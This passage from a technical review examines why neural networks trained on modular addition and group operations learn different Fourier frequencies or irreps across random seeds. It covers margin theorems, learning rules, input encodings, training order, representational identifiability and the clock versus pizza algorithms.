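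The number of frequencies that survive is more predictable than which ones do. Averaged over 100 random trials, the number rose with the modulus when the embedding size was fixed, and it rose as the embedding size increased from 16 to 128 when the modulus was fixed. The study describes the embedding as a limited resource, which would explain the second trend. A further experiment gives this explanation some support. With embeddings frozen at their random initial values, the test loss was much lower once the embedding had at least as many dimensions as the modulus, 59. At that size, the random embedding already contains every circle, and the next layer can extract each one with suitable weights.

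### Other groups

The sequel by He and colleagues' group extends the analysis from frequencies to irreps. It considers a network of squaring neurons that trains on a group's full multiplication table and has separate weights for the left input (θ₁), the right input (θ₂) and the output (ξ). For each irrep ρ of dimension d, the Fourier transform of a list of weights is a d×d matrix instead of one magnitude and one phase. Early training increases the quantity

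$$\sum_{\rho}d_\rho\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\hat\xi(\rho)^{*}\,\hat\theta_2(\rho)\,\hat\theta_1(\rho)\right)$$

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. This has the same structure as the sum for modular addition, with a product of three matrices in place of α²β cos D. The analysis keeps the total size of each list of weights fixed, so one irrep can gain only at the expense of the others.

The main theorem is that, with probability 1 over the random initial weights, every neuron ends up with a single non-trivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The proof lists all the states in which training could come to rest. Those with more than one irrep are either unstable or reachable only from a set of initial weights with probability zero. The theorem applies to an approximate loss that is accurate while the logits are small.

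The theorem also shows that each of the neuron's d×d matrices ends up with rank one, a result that has no counterpart in modular addition. For a real irrep, the input weights therefore have the form qᵀρ(g)v, where q and v are fixed vectors. Wu and colleagues found this form in networks trained on S_5, but in their networks v also belonged to a small set of vectors that the irrep permutes, which makes the weights constant on cosets. The theorem doesn't require this, so it can explain why a neuron responds to one irrep but not why it responds to cosets.

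For commutative groups with an odd number of elements, the paper proves that a neuron is equally likely to settle on any non-trivial irrep. This is because the random initial weights have the same distribution for each of these irreps, and the same growth equation applies to each.

This result goes further than the renaming argument, and it may explain why all 45 frequencies were about equally common modulo 91, even though they fall into three classes. The theorem doesn't cover even moduli such as 66, where frequency 33 is its own conjugate and networks did favour certain frequencies.

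In the experiments on S_4, a non-commutative group, large irreps came to dominate more neurons because they start with more of each neuron's weight. Measured by squared size, the sign irrep starts with about 4% of the weight, the two-dimensional irrep with 17%, and each of the two three-dimensional irreps with 37.5%. However, the highest possible contribution of an irrep to the sum above is proportional to 1/√d if the irrep is its own conjugate, so the sign irrep's ceiling is 1.7 times that of a three-dimensional irrep. The starting weights matter more than this difference because training improves on whatever a neuron starts with and doesn't select for the irrep with the highest ceiling.

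None of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S_5 learned the six-dimensional irrep. It starts with 30% of the weight, so it should have been very common if the same pattern held there. Those networks used ReLU and weight decay, trained on only part of the multiplication table, and had too few neurons for a complete circuit. An irrep's share of the initial weights may predict whether an isolated neuron learns it, but it is a poor predictor of whether a whole network keeps it.

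### Initial weights or training pairs?

Experiments differ in whether they vary the initial weights, the training pairs or both. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, draw new weights and new training pairs for each of 20 runs modulo 31. This design suits their question of whether a network can keep improving while its training loss is almost flat, but it can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the training pairs.

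| Experiment | Initial weights | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, main experiments | vary | all pairs |
| Wu and colleagues, 100 networks on S_5 | vary | fixed |
| *Survival of the Fittest Representation* | embedding fixed, the rest vary | vary |
| Kumar and Sankaranarayanan | vary | vary |
| *Grokking Can Be Steered*, comparing learning rules | fixed | fixed |

Changing only the initial weights can change the outcome, as Chughtai and colleagues showed in runs on identical training data. The effect of the training pairs is less clear because no experiment in the table changes the pairs while keeping all the initial weights the same. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, the variation between runs with the same embedding could come from the pairs, the hidden layers' weights, or both.

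Theory suggests that the choice of training pairs acts like random noise on the growth of each frequency. When some pairs are missing, the products of different waves no longer cancel exactly, so the frequencies interfere slightly with each other. Wang and colleagues calculate that the resulting gradient error is zero on average and give an upper bound on its variance. With correct labels, this bound is proportional to (1 − r)/r, where r is the share of pairs in the training set, so it is about nine times as large when training on 30% of the pairs as on 80%.

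They also compared the gradient in real training runs, which used 80% of the pairs, with a simplified gradient calculated for the full table. The cosine similarity was about 0.9, or an angle of about 26°. Noise of this size shouldn't matter much when one frequency has a clear lead in a neuron. But the leading frequencies are often only a few percent apart, and then a different sample of pairs could well change which one dominates.

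He and colleagues saw a similar disturbance when they trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. At the end of memorisation, around step 2,200, each neuron already had one main frequency, with noise at the others. The competition in that run was thus largely over before the network generalised.

The amount of training data seems to have little effect on the kind of solution a network learns. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) varied the share of data used for training from 30% to 70% in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another. All the networks used only six to eight frequencies.

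*Grokking Can Be Steered* compares runs that have the same initial weights and training pairs but different learning rules. Standard training with the optimiser Adam concentrates the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of the first layer's 256 neurons. Rescaling the gradients to be equally large for every neuron raised this number to 254, and the network still used waves to add. For a given learning rule, the number of neurons in use varied little between seeds.

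## When different seeds learn the same set

The seed can change which frequencies a network learns only if the network doesn't learn every frequency. Wide networks with one hidden layer often learn them all, so every seed gives the same set. The sets can also vary less between seeds when something else favours particular frequencies, such as how the inputs encode the numbers or the order of the training examples.

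### Networks with room for every frequency

The 512-neuron networks that He and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23 have about 47 neurons for each of the 11 frequencies. If each neuron settles on a frequency independently and with equal probability, the probability that any frequency goes unused is below one in 10²⁰. The seed then affects only which frequency and phase each neuron gets and, slightly, how many neurons each frequency has.

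Even the outputs hardly depend on the seed in such a network. He and colleagues consider squaring neurons with balanced phases, equal strengths and equal numbers of neurons at every frequency. The logit for answer c to the sum a + b is then proportional to

$$-1+\frac p2\,[c=a+b]+\frac p4\big([c=2a]+[c=2b]\big)$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p, and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. The answers 6 and 10 score 4.75 because they are the doubles of 3 and 5, and the other 20 answers all score −1. When He and colleagues used fewer frequencies with the same number of neurons, the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one was smaller.

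A shortage of neurons can't be the main reason other networks use so few frequencies. The MLPs that Chughtai and colleagues trained on C_113 had 128 neurons. If each neuron had learned one of the 56 frequencies independently of the others, the networks would have used about 50 frequencies, but they had only 10 to 15 key frequencies. Something in their training must have removed frequencies or stopped the neurons from learning them independently.

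### Why the largest margin needs every frequency

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that for one type of network, the full set of frequencies gives the largest margin when the total size of the weights is fixed. The margin is the network's smallest logit gap over all pairs of inputs. The size of the weights has to be fixed because a network can widen every gap by scaling them up.

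The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, one-hot inputs and the full addition table. It measures the size of the weights with an unusual norm, called L₂,₃: take the length of each neuron's list of weights, cube it, add up the cubes and take the cube root. The largest possible margin is then

$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}$$

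In any network that reaches it, each neuron has a single frequency, and every frequency has at least one neuron.

This follows from the sum of cosines that gives the logits, in which each cosine adds up to zero over all p answers. If the weights on the cosines add up to 1, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answers score −1/(p − 1) on average, so the average gap is p/(p − 1) whichever frequencies the network uses. The smallest gap can't be larger than the average, and it equals the average only if all the wrong answers tie, which requires every frequency to have the same weight. This is why, modulo 11, all five frequencies together gave the largest gap for a given total weight.

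The norm makes this comparison fair. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies both its output and the cube of its length by eight. A given total output therefore has the same norm whether it comes from a few large neurons or many small ones, and the network can spread its neurons over all frequencies without increasing the norm.

A network doesn't need to use waves to solve the task. Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that memorises the table with two neurons per pair of inputs. Its weights contain every frequency in equal amounts, and it answers every sum correctly, but with a smaller margin.

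The paper relies on an earlier theorem to connect the margin with training. As the penalty on the weights weakens, the margin of the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the maximum. This doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds that network, but it came close in the paper's experiments. A network of 500 squaring neurons, trained on addition modulo 71 with the L₂,₃ penalty, approached the theoretical maximum margin, and its neurons were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies.

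The result extends to some other groups whose irreps are all real. If d is the dimension of an irrep and χ its character, the condition is that the sum of

$$d^{3/2}\,\chi(g)$$

over all non-trivial irreps is negative for every element g except the identity. Then every network with the largest margin uses every non-trivial irrep. S_5 only just meets the condition, since the sum for a cycle of five is about −0.3. For groups that don't meet it, each neuron of a largest-margin network still has one irrep, but only some of the irreps appear.

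For S_5, the theorem therefore includes the six-dimensional irrep, which none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned. But the theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons, and those networks had 128. Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 2,000 squaring neurons on S_5, and the larger irreps ended up with more neurons, as in the solution they constructed for the proof.

### Why other networks keep only a handful

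These networks use every frequency, while the transformers of Nanda and colleagues used three to five out of 56. Morwani and colleagues have evidence that the difference doesn't come from squaring neurons or the L₂,₃ norm, although both are unusual. They also trained a 500-neuron ReLU network modulo 71 with the usual form of weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. Its neurons were less pure, typically with about 90% of their power at one frequency, but they were again spread almost evenly over all the frequencies.

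Several experiments have tested other differences between the set-ups, though not always on the same task.

| Difference | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and norm | Morwani and colleagues, ReLU with an ordinary penalty | still every frequency |
| Width | Chughtai and colleagues, 32 to 256 neurons on S_5 | no noticeable effect on which irreps networks learned |
| Share of pairs used for training | *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, 30% to 70% | six to eight frequencies throughout |
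| Size of the embedding | *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, 16 to 128 numbers | more frequencies survived in larger embeddings |

Differences in the strength of weight decay and in the number of weight matrices between input and output are also plausible causes, but this is conjecture. The networks with a full set have two matrices, one into the hidden layer and one out of it. The MLPs of Chughtai and colleagues have a third because they learn an embedding first. The networks in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, which kept three to five frequencies, have an embedding and two hidden layers.

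A rough calculation suggests why the number of matrices could matter. In a ReLU network with two matrices, doubling all the weights that belong to a frequency quadruples both its contribution to the logits and the squared size of those weights, which weight decay penalises. With three matrices, the contribution rises by a factor of eight while the penalty still rises by four, so a few strong frequencies incur a smaller penalty than many weak ones for the same total contribution.

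The table applies this to addition modulo 113. It gives the squared size of the weights that a network needs to reach a fixed logit gap, relative to a network that has the same number of matrices but uses all 56 frequencies. All the frequencies in a set have equal weight.

| Frequencies used | Two matrices | Three matrices |
|---|---|---|
| one | about 650 | about 20 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 2.1 | 0.73 |
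| all 56 | 1 | 1 |

With two matrices, the full set needs less than half as much weight as the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' main transformer. With three, the full set needs more weight than the five frequencies. A single frequency needs a lot of weight in both cases because its logit gap is so small. The calculation accounts only for the size of the logit gap and assumes that training finds solutions that need little weight, so it shows only that weight decay could have opposite effects in the two kinds of network. One could test this by adding a trained embedding to Morwani and colleagues' network, leaving everything else unchanged, and counting the frequencies at several strengths of weight decay.

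Partial training data probably matters less directly. Weight decay has most of its effect after a network has fitted its training examples, and with partial data a long period separates that point from generalisation. In He and colleagues' run on 75% of the pairs, weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron during this period. Each neuron then depended on its one remaining frequency, although this is different from removing a frequency from the whole network.

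### What the learning rule changes

*Grokking Can Be Steered* provides some evidence about weight decay, although it is about the number of neurons in use. Its networks for addition modulo 31 have three weight matrices. The learning rule combines the method that computes each neuron's learning signal with the optimiser that turns these signals into weight updates.

In the reference runs, training adds the weight decay term to the gradient before the Adam optimiser processes the sum. Adam largely ignores the sum's overall scale, so a neuron's update depends on the size of its gradient relative to the decay term. If the gradient is relatively small, the neuron mostly shrinks. When the networks first fit the training set, nearly all 256 neurons in the first layer are in use. By the time test accuracy reaches 95%, the effective number of neurons has fallen to 59–67% of the layer.

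Giving every neuron a gradient of the same size prevents this. Rescaling only each neuron's decay term also prevents it, which links the loss of neurons to weight decay.

The networks with equal gradients also rely on more frequencies. The table gives the test accuracy when only the strongest of the 15 frequencies in the input weights are kept.

| Strongest frequencies kept | Reference | Equal gradients |
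|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 42% |
| 6 | 86% | 69% |
| 8 | 97% | 86% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% |

A third learning rule, deep feedback control, replaces the usual gradient with the signal from a controller that pushes the outputs towards their targets. Networks trained with it need 9.3 frequencies on average to keep 95% of their accuracy, compared with 6.7 for the reference.

Nothing in these results suggests that a learning rule selects particular frequencies, although the paper's title refers to selecting solutions. The logits of networks trained with different rules have correlations between 0.427 and 0.467. The logits of two networks trained with the same rule but different seeds have a correlation of 0.446, so sharing a rule doesn't make networks noticeably more alike.

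A learning rule can still reduce the variation between seeds by making the learned sets of frequencies larger. Two random sets of seven frequencies out of 15 share 3.3 on average, or 47% of each set. Sets of nine share 5.4, or 60%.

### Inputs that favour some frequencies

Unlike one-hot inputs, other encodings can contain some frequencies more strongly than others. *Alternating Gradient Flows* studies what happens then.

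In its experiment on addition modulo 20, the code for 0 is a list of 20 numbers, and the code for any other number a is the same list shifted by a places, wrapping around at the end. The network receives the codes for a and b and must produce the code for a + b. The list for 0 is the sum of three cosines, at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5, so their powers (the squared coefficients) are 100, 25 and 6.25. The network has 18 squaring neurons, starts from very small weights and trains on all the pairs with a squared-error loss.

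The network learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5. The loss plateaued before each new frequency and then dropped sharply. During each plateau, neurons with negligible weights align with whichever frequency would reduce the remaining error most. Once some of them grow large enough to affect the output, they fit that frequency and remove it from the error, and the process repeats with the next strongest frequency.

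The pull towards a frequency is proportional to the cube of its coefficient, because the coefficient enters once through each of the two inputs and once through the target. The table gives the relative pull of each frequency and the loss, starting from 6.56, that the theory predicts after the network has learned that frequency.

| Frequency | Coefficient | Relative pull | Predicted loss afterwards |
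|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 64 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

According to the theory, if the initial weights are small enough, neurons turn towards the strongest remaining frequency from almost any starting point. The seed still affects the phases and which neurons grow first, but not the order in which the network learns the frequencies.

Every seed gives the same final set in this experiment for the rather trivial reason that the other seven frequencies have coefficients of zero. They are absent from both the inputs and the target, so no network could learn them. The order in which the networks learn the frequencies is more informative. If all the coefficients were non-zero but unequal, a network that stopped training early or had too few neurons should keep the strongest frequencies, whatever its seed.

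Making a coefficient 10% larger increases the pull by a third. Random initial magnitudes within a neuron often differ by more than 10%, so with ordinary initial weights a small advantage would probably only shift the odds. A factor of two, as in the experiment, should usually decide the outcome.

Marchetti and colleagues extend the theory to all finite groups. The shifted list becomes a list that the group's elements rearrange, and each irrep ρ has a Fourier coefficient that is a d×d matrix. For two inputs, the network learns the irreps in decreasing order of

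$$\frac{\lVert\hat x(\rho)\rVert^{3}}{\sqrt{C_\rho\,d_\rho}}$$

where the double bars stand for the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and C is 1 if the irrep is its own complex conjugate and 2 otherwise. With one-hot inputs the top of the fraction is always 1, which leaves the weak preference for small irreps. The encoding can easily override it. On S_5, a coefficient that is 35% larger is enough to put the six-dimensional irrep ahead of the sign irrep. For sequences of ten elements, where the preference is stronger, it would have to be about twice as large.

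Marchetti and colleagues describe their result as a form of strong universality, because networks learn lower-dimensional irreps before higher-dimensional ones. Dimension doesn't fully determine the order for one-hot inputs, which Chughtai and colleagues used. The theorem assumes that no two irreps have the same score, but with one-hot inputs the two four-dimensional irreps of S_5 tie, as do the two five-dimensional ones and all the frequencies of C_113. The seed can still determine which of the tied irreps a network learns first.

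The final set should be the same for every seed if the network is wide enough to learn every irrep in the encoding. In the paper's construction for two inputs, a width of 12 times the sum of the cubes of the irreps' dimensions is enough, which is about 7,150 neurons for S_5. For addition modulo 113 with squaring neurons, 678 neurons are enough. Narrower networks often perform well by learning a partial solution, so their final set again depends on which irreps they learn first.

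### The order of the training examples

Most of the experiments on this subject use full-batch training, in which the examples have no order, so order can't explain the differences between seeds. With small batches, the order of the examples can have a large effect. LeDoux found that a fixed order made networks trained on addition modulo 9,973 learn the same fundamental frequency in every seed.

The frequency was 101 because of the order of the training pairs. LeDoux sorted them by the remainder when a is divided by 99, and then by a, so a mostly rises in steps of 99 through the list. On the circle for frequency 101, a step of 99 is one full turn plus 0.9 degrees, so consecutive values of a are at almost the same angle. Each batch of 256 pairs contains only eight or nine values of a, which span about 8 degrees. Frequency 101 comes closest to one full turn per step because 9,973 divided by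 99 is 100.7, which rounds to 101.

LeDoux explains the effect of order through the way consecutive updates interact. If the network trains on batch A and then on batch B, the gradient for B is approximately

$$\nabla L_B-\eta\,H_B\,\nabla L_A$$

where η is the learning rate and H_B describes the curvature of the loss on batch B. The second term depends on which batch came before. With a new random order in every epoch, these terms point in different directions and mostly cancel over time. With a fixed order, the same batches follow each other in every epoch and the terms add up.

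The order affected more than one frequency. After 101, the network learned 202, 404, 808 and so on, doubling each time (modulo 9,973, counting k and 9,973 − k as the same frequency). The 14 strongest frequencies at the end of training all belonged to this series.

Six runs with different initial weights and training pairs all peaked at frequency 101, which is evidence that the order outweighs the seed. With 4,986 frequencies available, this can't be a coincidence. One of the six stalled at a test accuracy of 20% to 25%, apparently because it failed to learn enough of the later frequencies.

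A random order that stayed the same in every epoch also worked, but in the run that LeDoux analysed, the peak was at 2205 by epoch 7, and 3234 had overtaken it by the end. The seed also determines the order in that set-up, so a new seed would presumably lead to different frequencies through the order as well as the initial weights.

These networks trained on only 0.3% of the pairs. With 26.5% of the pairs modulo 97, networks generalised under random reshuffling too, and a fixed order made training only about 20% faster in the one seed tested. The order of the examples may therefore influence the frequencies much less when there is plenty of training data.

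### Recurring periods in language models

By contrast, the inputs to pretrained language models are not symmetric between numbers. Marchetti and colleagues cite two studies (Zhou et al., 2024; Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) that found Fourier features in large language models doing arithmetic. These features are waves, usually described by their period, the distance after which they repeat. Periods such as 2, 5 and 10 keep appearing.

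Decimal notation is the obvious explanation for the shared periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so it carries information about the last digit. Any function of the last digit is a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, and the shared periods are the whole numbers in this list. The wave with period 2 separates even from odd numbers. For a prime modulus, all frequencies are equivalent because the numbers can be renamed, but this argument doesn't apply here, because renaming 7 as 14 in text would change how the numbers are written and which of them are common.

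The match between the periods and the notation doesn't prove that the notation is the cause. Some models receive a number such as 347 as a single symbol, so they have to learn about its digits from how the number is used. People also prefer multiples of 5 and 10 for prices, ages and estimates, which could favour the same periods even if the model never needed the last digit for arithmetic. Different language models often train on much of the same text, so agreement between them doesn't show which feature of the text is responsible.

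A more direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on numbers written in base 12. If the notation is the cause, waves with periods 3, 4, 6 and 12 should largely replace those with periods 5 and 10. Training each version from several seeds would also show whether the periods are as stable across seeds as they seem to be across models.

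## Whether networks with different frequencies compute the same thing

Two networks trained from different seeds can agree on every sum without sharing a frequency. Among the five transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, seven of the ten pairs share no key frequency, and the other three share one each. Whether such networks compute the same thing depends on whether we compare their predictions, logits, internal features, circuits, or a more general description of their method.

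Networks with different frequencies make the same predictions but rank the wrong answers differently. For example, modulo 11, networks with frequencies {1, 3} and {2, 5} rank different wrong answers second.

### Logits and embeddings with nothing in common

In the ideal form, a network's logits are a weighted sum of cosines of a + b − c. To compare two such networks, we need the sum of the product of two cosines over all answers c. A product of cosines at frequencies j and k is half the sum of a cosine at frequency j − k and one at frequency j + k. As c runs through the p answers, a + b − c takes every value modulo p once, and a cosine adds up to zero over these values unless its frequency is a multiple of p. For j and k between 1 and (p − 1)/2, that happens only if j = k, so

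$$\sum_{c}\cos\frac{2\pi j(a+b-c)}{p}\,\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}=\begin{cases}p/2 & j=k\\ 0 & j\neq k\end{cases}$$

If the networks have key frequencies K and K′ with weights α and α′, the correlation of their logits is therefore

$$r=\frac{\sum_{k\in K\cap K'}\alpha_k\alpha'_k}{\sqrt{\sum_{k\in K}\alpha_k^2\;\sum_{k\in K'}\alpha_k'^2}}$$

This is zero if the networks share no frequency, whatever the weights. With equal weights, it is the number of shared frequencies divided by √(|K| × |K′|). Nanda and colleagues' main transformer and the run with frequencies 17, 32, 42 and 51 share only 42, which gives 1/√20, or about 0.22.

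The embeddings behave in the same way. A standard score for comparing internal vectors is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling the vectors doesn't change it. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives the linear version as

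$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

X and Y are the two embedding matrices, with one row per number and columns that average to zero, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the ideal form, every column of X is a mixture of waves at the first network's frequencies, and every column of Y is a mixture at the second's. The same rule holds for sines as for cosines, so if the networks share no frequency, every entry of XᵀY is zero, so the CKA is zero too.

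This is lower than the score for two random embeddings. With 113 numbers and 128 coordinates, random embeddings score about 0.53, because linear CKA is far from zero when there are about as many coordinates as examples. By this measure, training makes the two embeddings less alike.

Real networks are more similar across seeds when there are few frequencies to choose from. With modulus 31, *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports a CKA of 0.57 between the first hidden layers of different seeds and a logit correlation of 0.446. Two random sets of seven equally strong frequencies out of 15 would give a similar logit correlation, 0.47 on average. The match is partly a coincidence, because the logits only partly follow the cosine formula. The rest is less alike between seeds, so the cosine parts have to correlate at about 0.60 to produce the reported value. Presumably the weaker frequencies, which the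 calculation ignores, add to the correlation between the cosine parts.

These differences matter to anyone intervening in a network. Removing frequency 14 would badly damage the main transformer but barely affect one that doesn't use that frequency.

### When relabelling makes two networks match

Renaming the numbers by multiplying them all by a constant modulo p multiplies all of a network's frequencies by a common factor. With one-hot inputs, we could do this to a trained network by reordering the rows of the embedding and the columns of the output matrix, leaving everything in between unchanged. Two networks related in this way differ only in the order of those rows and columns, so it seems reasonable to say that they compute the same thing, even though their logits may be uncorrelated.

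If two networks each use a single frequency, they can always be matched by relabelling the numbers, which means multiplying them all by the same constant. If the networks use several frequencies, the same constant has to match all of them at once, and no constant does this for any two of the five transformers modulo 113. Relabelling also cannot match the S_5 networks that use the standard irrep with those that use the standard irrep times the sign.

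*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* compares neurons by allowing a different relabelling for each frequency. If we allow this, every network can be matched. This shows that the parts are alike, but it ignores the relations between frequencies, and those relations determine which wrong answers come close to the right one.

Two networks that both use frequency 14 may have little else in common. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) examines the five strongest embedding frequencies in each of six transformers trained modulo 113, and warns against treating equal frequency numbers in different runs as the same learned object. Networks with the same frequency number share a wave, but the wave's strength, the neurons that use it and the near-ties it has to break can differ between them.

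### A theorem that seems to forbid this

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that two models with the same output probabilities must have the same final representations, up to an invertible linear map. Their theorem covers models of the form

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)}$$

where f(x) is a list of M numbers that represents the input, and g(y) is the list of output weights for answer y. Most classifiers and language models have this form, and so do the networks for modular addition.

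The proof starts from the log-ratio of the probabilities of two answers y and y₀, which in each model is f(x)ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)). If the models' probabilities agree, their log-ratios do too. M pairs of answers with linearly independent difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) then give M equations, so f(x) in one model is an invertible linear function of f(x) in the other. This linear independence, called the diversity condition, requires at least M + 1 possible answers.

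Taken literally, the diversity condition fails for Nanda and colleagues' transformer because it has 512 hidden neurons and only 113 answers. But its outputs depend almost entirely on ten combinations of those neurons, a cosine and a sine of a + b for each key frequency. If we treat these ten numbers as the final representation, then M = 10 and 113 answers are more than enough. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, also proved a version of the result for language models that doesn't need the diversity condition.

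The theorem assumes that two networks assign the same probabilities, so it doesn't apply to networks with different frequencies. Their logits differ, and so do the probabilities they assign to wrong answers. The theorem's contrapositive also implies that their probabilities must differ somewhere, because the waves at one set of frequencies are not linear combinations of the waves at the other.

Wide networks that learn every frequency come closer to meeting the premise. He and colleagues trained such networks modulo 23. The outputs use 22 waves, and the 23 possible answers are exactly the minimum number that the diversity condition requires. The final representations of networks trained from different seeds should therefore be linearly related, to the extent that the networks' probabilities agree.

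### Two networks that are both almost certain

Two networks with near-zero loss assign almost equal probabilities, because both put nearly all the probability on the right answer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the representations of such networks need not be almost linearly related.

Their construction makes a second model from a first by shuffling its output vectors among the answers and moving the input representations to match. Lengthening the output vectors then makes both models more certain. This brings the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, towards zero without changing the representations. In a numerical example, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation,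 which is 1 for linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001.

Multiplying the frequencies of an addition network by a constant is a shuffle of this kind. The table shows this for the frequency sets {1, 3} and {2, 5} modulo 11, with every cosine multiplied by the same factor. The logit distance is the length of the difference between the two vectors of 11 logits.

| Factor | Probability of the right answer | KL divergence | Logit distance | Logit correlation |
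|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.44 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.45 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 98.6% | 0.068 | 18.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 99.994% | 0.0006 | 37.5 | 0 |

As the factor increases, the two networks' probabilities become almost identical while their logits move further apart. All the evidence about which frequencies a network uses is in the tiny probabilities of the wrong answers, which hardly affect the KL divergence. The probabilities would become equal only if both networks were completely certain, which is impossible with finite weights.

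A measure based on logits does better. In a sequel, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved that if the distance between two models' logits is small compared with how much the logits vary, the models' final representations are close to linearly related. In the table, this distance and the variation grow together, so the guarantee never becomes useful.

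They also proved that a small KL divergence implies a small logit distance if neither model gives any answer a probability below some τ (less than 1/3):

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}$$

For well-trained addition networks, this is far too weak. At a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the main transformer assigns the 112 wrong answers an average probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ each, so the factor multiplying the divergence is at least 7 × 10¹¹.

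Image classifiers trained on the same task can also differ in which answers they represent as neighbours, much as networks with different frequencies do. The 2025 paper compares two such classifiers, each with a final representation of only two numbers. In one, the cluster of truck images lies between the cars and the ships, and in the other it lies between the cars and the horses. The two have almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. They are not an example of the limit, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1.

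*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls a model statistically identifiable if training it repeatedly gives the same representations up to some simple transformation, and finds that this nearly holds for some pretrained models. The transformers trained on addition modulo 113 clearly fail this test if the transformation must be linear. One reason may be that their training data don't determine how to rank the wrong answers to a sum. Text constrains the relative probabilities of several plausible next words, although Nielsen and colleagues point out that most words are still very improbable.

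### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can also have the same frequencies and combine the inputs in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared transformers trained on addition modulo 59. They gave the name "clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which multiplies waves to add the angles of a and b. In a transformer whose attention was fixed, so that it always weighted both inputs equally, they found another method, the "pizza". With w for the angle of a single step, it works as follows:

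1. The embedding places a and b on a circle, as in the clock.
2. The network averages the two points. Their midpoint is cos(w(a−b)/2) times the point at angle w(a+b)/2.
3. The neurons take absolute values. This removes the sign of the first factor and, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, it also doubles the angle to w(a+b).
4. The output matrix compares the result with every answer c.

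The name comes from the second step. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so each sum owns a pair of thin, opposite slices of the disc. The resulting logit is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The clock's logit is the pizza's logit without the first factor. The MLP with squaring neurons closely resembles the pizza, since its factor 1 + cos(w(a−b)) equals 2cos²(w(a−b)/2).

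The pizza works badly when a and b are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding of the pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. The clock network reached 100% with three. They also found that each of the three circles in the pizza network had a companion at twice the frequency. The companion's contribution to the logits is

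$$-\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

which favours the right answer most strongly when a and b are opposite. With all six circles, the accuracy was 100%.

For each isolated circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula 75%. A good fit to one formula doesn't rule out the other, though. *Grokking Can Be Steered* found that the clock formula explains 81% of the variance of perfect pizza logits. (The exact share for a large modulus is 8/π².)

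Zhong and colleagues therefore used two other measures:

- Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two embeddings affect a logit in the same way. It was 99% for the pizza network, which only uses the sum of the embeddings, and 33% for the clock network.
- Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the difference a − b determines the right answer's logit, and close to 1 if the difference has no effect. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

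To test what determines whether a network learns the clock or the pizza, Zhong and colleagues mixed trained attention with constant attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly trained attention tended to learn the clock, and those with mostly constant attention tended to learn the pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of trained attention before they switched to the clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, which still produces a single number for each pair of positions. The change from pizza to clock was gradual, which also suggests that some networks use the clock for some frequencies and the pizza for others. The method depends mainly on the architecture, while the seed determines the frequencies, although the seed could also affect which method a network learns when it is near the boundary.

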